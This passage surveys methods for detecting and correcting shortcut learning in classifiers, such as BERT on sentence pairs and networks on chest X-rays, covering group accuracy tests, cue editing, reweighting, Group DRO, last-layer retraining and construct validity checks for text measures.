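The simplest test needs only a model's outputs and some labelled cases in which the suspected cue no longer accompanies the category. If accuracy falls sharply on these cases, the model was probably using the cue. Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It judged 90.2% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 33.8% of pairs in which shared words are misleading. If the second set were merely harder, accuracy would fall towards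 50%, the level of guessing. A score well below that suggests that the model was following a cue that now pointed to the wrong answer. The test can detect only the cues that researchers think to test.

A related test counts errors separately for each combination of category and cue, which requires a label for the cue on every test case. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1% but only 74.9% on the worst combination. The average was high despite those errors because the researchers weighted each combination by its share of the training images, and 4,555 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on its usual background.

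Rare groups also make this test imprecise. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 images. In a test group of that size, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. And a gap in accuracy between groups can have causes other than a proxy, such as a disease that looks different in men and women.

### Control tasks

Researchers who don't know which cue to look for can train a model to predict something the input shouldn't reveal, as the knee X-ray study did with whether patients consumed beans or beer. If the model scores above chance, the images contain some cue. The score doesn't show what the cue is or whether a model trained for a real diagnosis uses it.

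The reverse control is to withhold the image and predict the target from the suspected cue alone. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) predicted ten chest X-ray findings from only the patient's age, race and sex, and did better than chance for eight. This shows that a shortcut is available, though a model may not use it.

### Editing the cue

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cue from an input and check whether the output changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this test for text classifiers in *UNMASK*.

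1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains 'never'".
2. A program keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
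4. The program measures how the classifier's probability for the associated label changes:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

A classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average probability falls by more than a set amount and the fall is statistically significant.

The researchers applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns in the training data. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. Neither model relied on one of the stronger patterns, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present. Even a strong correlation in the data is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

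For film reviews, the method could test 13 patterns and detected no reliance on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because words such as "great" are how people express an opinion rather than an accidental sign of it. But the result also depends on the edits. A rewrite that keeps a review positive presumably replaces one positive word with another, so even a classifier that only counted positive words might show no reliance.

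UNMASK can find a style or topic only if a simple rule describes it. Its edits preserved the right answer in 94 of the 100 cases the researchers checked, but they can still change other properties of the text. An edit often removes several patterns at once, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them.

### Varying what a model encodes

X-rays are difficult to edit cleanly, but researchers can change what the model encodes instead. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained networks to diagnose disease and estimate age from the same features. Each update to the encoder was the sum of the change that improved the diagnosis and s times the change that improved the age estimate. A positive s made the encoder keep more information about age, and a negative s made it discard some.

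The researchers trained models with 25 values of s and five random starts for each value, giving 125 models. For each model, they measured how well a probe could estimate age and how much the error rates changed with age. They calculated the rank correlation between these two measures. In the table below, a positive correlation means that models encoding age more strongly tended to be less fair.

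| Training data for fluid around the lungs | Age difference between sick and healthy patients | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Deliberately biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

How strongly a model encoded age, by itself, poorly predicted how much its error rate varied with age. Among models that could estimate age about equally well, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

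The test also found a shortcut involving race in models for detecting enlarged hearts, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For a skin model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and error rates varied strongly with age. The correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the X-ray models, so a weak shortcut is still possible.

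Shortcut testing needs labels for the attribute and models that vary widely in how strongly they encode it. It can detect a shortcut in a training setup, but it doesn't measure how many patients the shortcut affects.

### Locating the cue in the image

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to find where in an image a shortcut lies. It compares three models: the one under test, a reference model trained on data that balance the attribute and the target, and a model trained to predict the attribute. A heat-map method scores each region of every test image, and OSCAR takes each region's median rank for each model. It then removes whatever the reference model's ranking explains and correlates what remains:

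ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute),

where e_test and e_attribute are the leftover parts of the two rankings. A high ρ means that the model under test and the attribute model favour the same regions to a degree that the reference model does not explain.

The researchers created a strong shortcut by including only 50 images, out of 10,000, that broke the correlation. The value of ρ was then 0.85–0.97 for hair colour and sex in photographs of faces, and 0.76–0.92 for fluid around the lungs and sex in X-rays. It fell as they added more images that broke the correlation. Probe results were nearly the same for the shortcut model and the reference model. With one network on the X-rays, the probe recovered sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the shortcut model and 0.91 from the reference model.

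OSCAR's maps can also be used to reduce the influence of suspect regions when a model makes a prediction. On faces, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.8% to 74.8% with one network and from 17.2% to 38.0% with another. On X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with the first network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with the second. The signs of sex seemed to be spread across the X-rays, which may have left no small region to suppress. OSCAR requires that the attribute be labeled and that the images line up with one another.

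### Agreement between detectors

Other detectors work only on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a trained model computes from its inputs. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) compares 13 of them. In tests of 12 detectors on artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. But when some of the numbers were then shifted by 0.2 standard deviations to create a weak shortcut, only five detectors found it, so the same rule would have missed it.

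On chest X-rays, after excluding the three unreliable detectors, between two and five of the remaining ten found signs of the patient's sex, and between two and four found signs of race. Linear probes found sex but missed race, which the developers take as a sign that the models encode race more diffusely. However, the probes in Kim and colleagues' study recovered race with an AUC of 0.83. The probes here may also have missed race because the samples were smaller, at about 1,500 and 2,000 images, and the cut-offs were fixed. All of these detectors test whether a model encodes an attribute, not whether it relies on that attribute.

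### Reweighting and the worst-off group

Once researchers know the cue, they can change the training so that relying on it no longer lowers the average loss. *Reweighting* gives more weight to examples with rare combinations of cue and label. In the 85%/95% example, a weight of 10 for cases where the cue is wrong and 0.53 for the rest makes the cue no better than chance. The best predictor then does not use the cue and is right 85% of the time. This is 35 points better than relying on the cue where it has stopped working, and 10 points worse where it still holds. The uneven weights also make training less precise, because 1,000 examples weighted this way are about as informative as 190 equally weighted ones.

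*Group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimisation, trains for the group with the largest average loss. It looks for parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In practice, the program gradually increases the weight of whichever groups are doing worst.

*Just Train Twice* does not need cue labels during training. It trains a first model briefly, gives extra weight to the examples that model got wrong, and trains again. For example, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used a weight of 100 on most of its datasets. The method assumes that the first model's errors mark the cases where the cue fails, but some of the misclassified examples may just be difficult or mislabeled.

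Kirichenko and colleagues proposed *deep feature reweighting*, which replaces only the last layer of a trained network. They trained the new layer on ten small random sets, each with equal numbers from every group, and averaged the weights. The table compares the methods on four tasks, listed here with their misleading cues: recognising water birds (the background), blond hair (the person's sex), logical relations between sentences (words such as "never"), and toxic comments (mentions of social groups). Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

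| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue labels used for | Nothing | Tuning only | Training and tuning | Last layer and tuning |
| Birds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Hair | 46.9% (95.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Sentences | 65.9% (82.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
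| Comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

All three remedies raised accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy. Replacing the last layer worked about as well as Group DRO, needed far fewer cue labels, and takes only minutes on one GPU.

Retraining only the last layer of a network can't do much if the earlier layers supply poor features. On images whose shape and texture conflict, a standard network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with full training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining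 on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Doing without labels for the cue

Labels for a proxy feature are expensive, and nobody can supply them if the feature is unknown. A method that trains without these labels may still use them for tuning, and papers differ on whether to count such a method as label-free. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's behaviour, as using no group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) places EIIL among the methods that use group labels for validation, and lists only ordinary training, GEORGE and ExMap as using none.

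Ravuru and Srivastava replaced hand-made labels with the rules that UNMASK found. On toxic comments, they divided the data by these rules and retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with hand-made labels. The same approach failed on sentence pairs, where it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Combining the main model with a simple one given only the cues worked better there, raising accuracy on HANS, the test with misleading shared words, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

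Group labels generated by software can also be wrong. Delzer and Bender tested several remedies using labels from SpRAy, a program that sorts images by their heat maps. In some cases, one remedy's results differed by more than 10 percentage points from its results with the true labels. For some datasets, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

Korakakis and colleagues' method, InterpoLL, uses a very small language model to find unusual examples. If the small model gets an example right, training mixes the main model's features for it with those of an example that has the same label but that the small model got wrong:

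zᵢ = (1 − λ) f_enc(xᵢ) + λ f_enc(xⱼ).

Here f_enc is the encoder, xᵢ is the first example, xⱼ is the second, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Mixing weakens the cue but keeps the label correct. Across three sentence-pair tasks, average accuracy on test data with broken correlations rose from 50.7% to 67.1%, compared with 63.2% for Group DRO. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed (87.8% and 87.4%). Like Just Train Twice, InterpoLL assumes that the examples a model gets wrong are the ones where a cue fails.

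### Changing the images

Distorting or cropping images may hide a cue without requiring labels for it. Wang and colleagues randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and bulged chest X-rays. Networks trained on the distorted images were worse at identifying Black patients (the AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.826) but still recognised sex almost perfectly (the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.986).

They report that training diagnostic models this way reduced the differences in error rate between groups by 5.45% for race (from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points), 13.94% for age (from 20.8 to 17.9) and 22.22% for sex (from 2.7 to 2.1). The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. The largest relative improvement was for sex, the attribute that the distortions hid least, so hiding demographic cues may not be what made the models fairer. The AUC for the diagnoses fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724.

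Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs or blanked out everything beyond them. Both methods made a probe worse at recovering race at an outside hospital, but not at the hospital that supplied the training data. At the outside hospital, cropping barely changed the diagnostic AUC (0.742 and 0.738), but blanking lowered it to 0.696, perhaps because blanking removes useful context and creates artificial edges.

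They also tried evening out the contrast within small tiles of each image, which had no noticeable effect on how well the probe recovered race at either hospital. This is a little surprising, since Burns and colleagues had predicted race from shades of grey alone. The baseline model was already trained on rotated and flipped images and used only frontal views, so these methods might matter more in a less careful setup.

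### Erasing a direction

If a model encodes a cue along one direction in its features, researchers can subtract that direction. For a feature vector z and a direction u of length 1, the result is

z′ = z − (z · u)u.

Finding u, the cue's direction, requires examples labeled for the cue. Erasing u also removes part of any useful signal with a similar direction. For example, if the directions for age and disease have a cosine of 0.6, erasing the age direction removes 0.6², or 36%, of the disease signal's squared length.

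Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, a more refined version of this method. On toxic comments, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. On sentence pairs, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. Removing the direction for sex from Achara and colleagues' shortcut models did not affect performance. The direction a probe finds may not be the one the model relies on, and a model can encode information in ways that subtracting one direction doesn't remove.

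### What data alone cannot settle

All of these remedies require some way to tell the intended feature from the cue. If both match the label in every training example, a model that uses the intended feature and a model that uses the cue have the same loss, and the data can't show which is right.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, give a related proof for text without labels. Suppose that every document comes from two hidden numbers: c, the concept of interest, such as how novel the document is, and z, its topic. The two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Now mix them:

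c′ = (c + z)/√2 and z′ = (c − z)/√2.

The mixtures c′ and z′ are independent and standard normal, like the concept c and the topic z. A process that starts from c′ and z′, converts them back to c and z, and then writes the document produces exactly the same texts, so no amount of text is enough to determine which pair is the real one. A model might learn c′, which has a correlation of 0.71 with both the concept and the topic.

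The same argument works for any rotation of any number of such factors. It relies on the factors having a normal distribution, which looks the same after a rotation. Other assumptions about the factors could make the concept recoverable, but they would have to come from outside the data.

Researchers can also use interventions, such as editing a sentence, or data from several environments, as with the invariance criterion. In practice, defining the environments may require identifying the cue first. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested invariant training using the background as the environment for the birds and the person's sex as the environment for hair colour.

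People may have good reasons to keep a cue even after identifying it. Brown and colleagues note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model without this information may diagnose less well. The method used to reduce reliance on a cue also affects performance. On Brown and colleagues' deliberately biased data, discouraging the network from encoding age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly lowered diagnostic performance. Balancing the original training data removed the link between encoding age and unfairness without lowering performance, with an AUC of 0.883 compared with 0.882. A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another, as several did when Yang and colleagues tested chest X-ray models.

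### Validating measures of social concepts

Researchers also use text embeddings to measure concepts such as novelty, creativity and bias. A common measure is the *cosine similarity* of two documents, which is 1 if their embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A study might call a paper novel if its similarity to earlier work is low.

Li and colleagues show how topic can dominate such a score. If each embedding consists of a part c for the concept and a part z for everything else, the similarity of documents 1 and 2 is

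(c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

where ‖e‖ is the length of the whole embedding. Suppose that two papers have completely different ideas, so c₁ · c₂ = 0, but share a topic. If c has length 1 and z has length 3, the similarity is 9/10, and the second paper appears to contain little that is new.

In May 2026 they proposed the *Construct Validity Protocol*, a procedure for checking these measures. Researchers first define the concept, list what might be mistaken for it, and choose examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then design a measure that reduces the influence of topic and style. One option is to have a language model rewrite each text without the concept, then subtract the rewrite's score from the original's. Like UNMASK's edits, a rewrite may change other things too.

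Finally, they report up to five kinds of evidence:

- *Stability*: the score changes little after small changes to the method.
- *Agreement*: it matches an independent measure, such as expert ratings.
- *Distinctness*: topic, style and length don't explain it, and it helps predict human labels beyond what they can.
- *Known groups*: it separates the agreed high and low examples.
- *Prediction*: it predicts outcomes that the concept should affect, and fails to predict one that the concept should not.

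Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven fully reported on stability, but only one showed full agreement with an independent measure and none fully established distinctness.

Researchers also tried the stability and distinctness checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. The score was fairly stable across eight versions of the method, but topic explained 78% of its variation, which counts as a warning sign under the protocol. The warning may be misleading here because the "topic" variables came from the words in each comment, presumably including "thanks". Without the score, these variables and measures of length and style predicted the human labels for gratitude with an AUC of 0.966. To apply the distinctness check, researchers first have to decide which words belong to the concept and which belong to the topic, a decision they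 can't make from the text alone.
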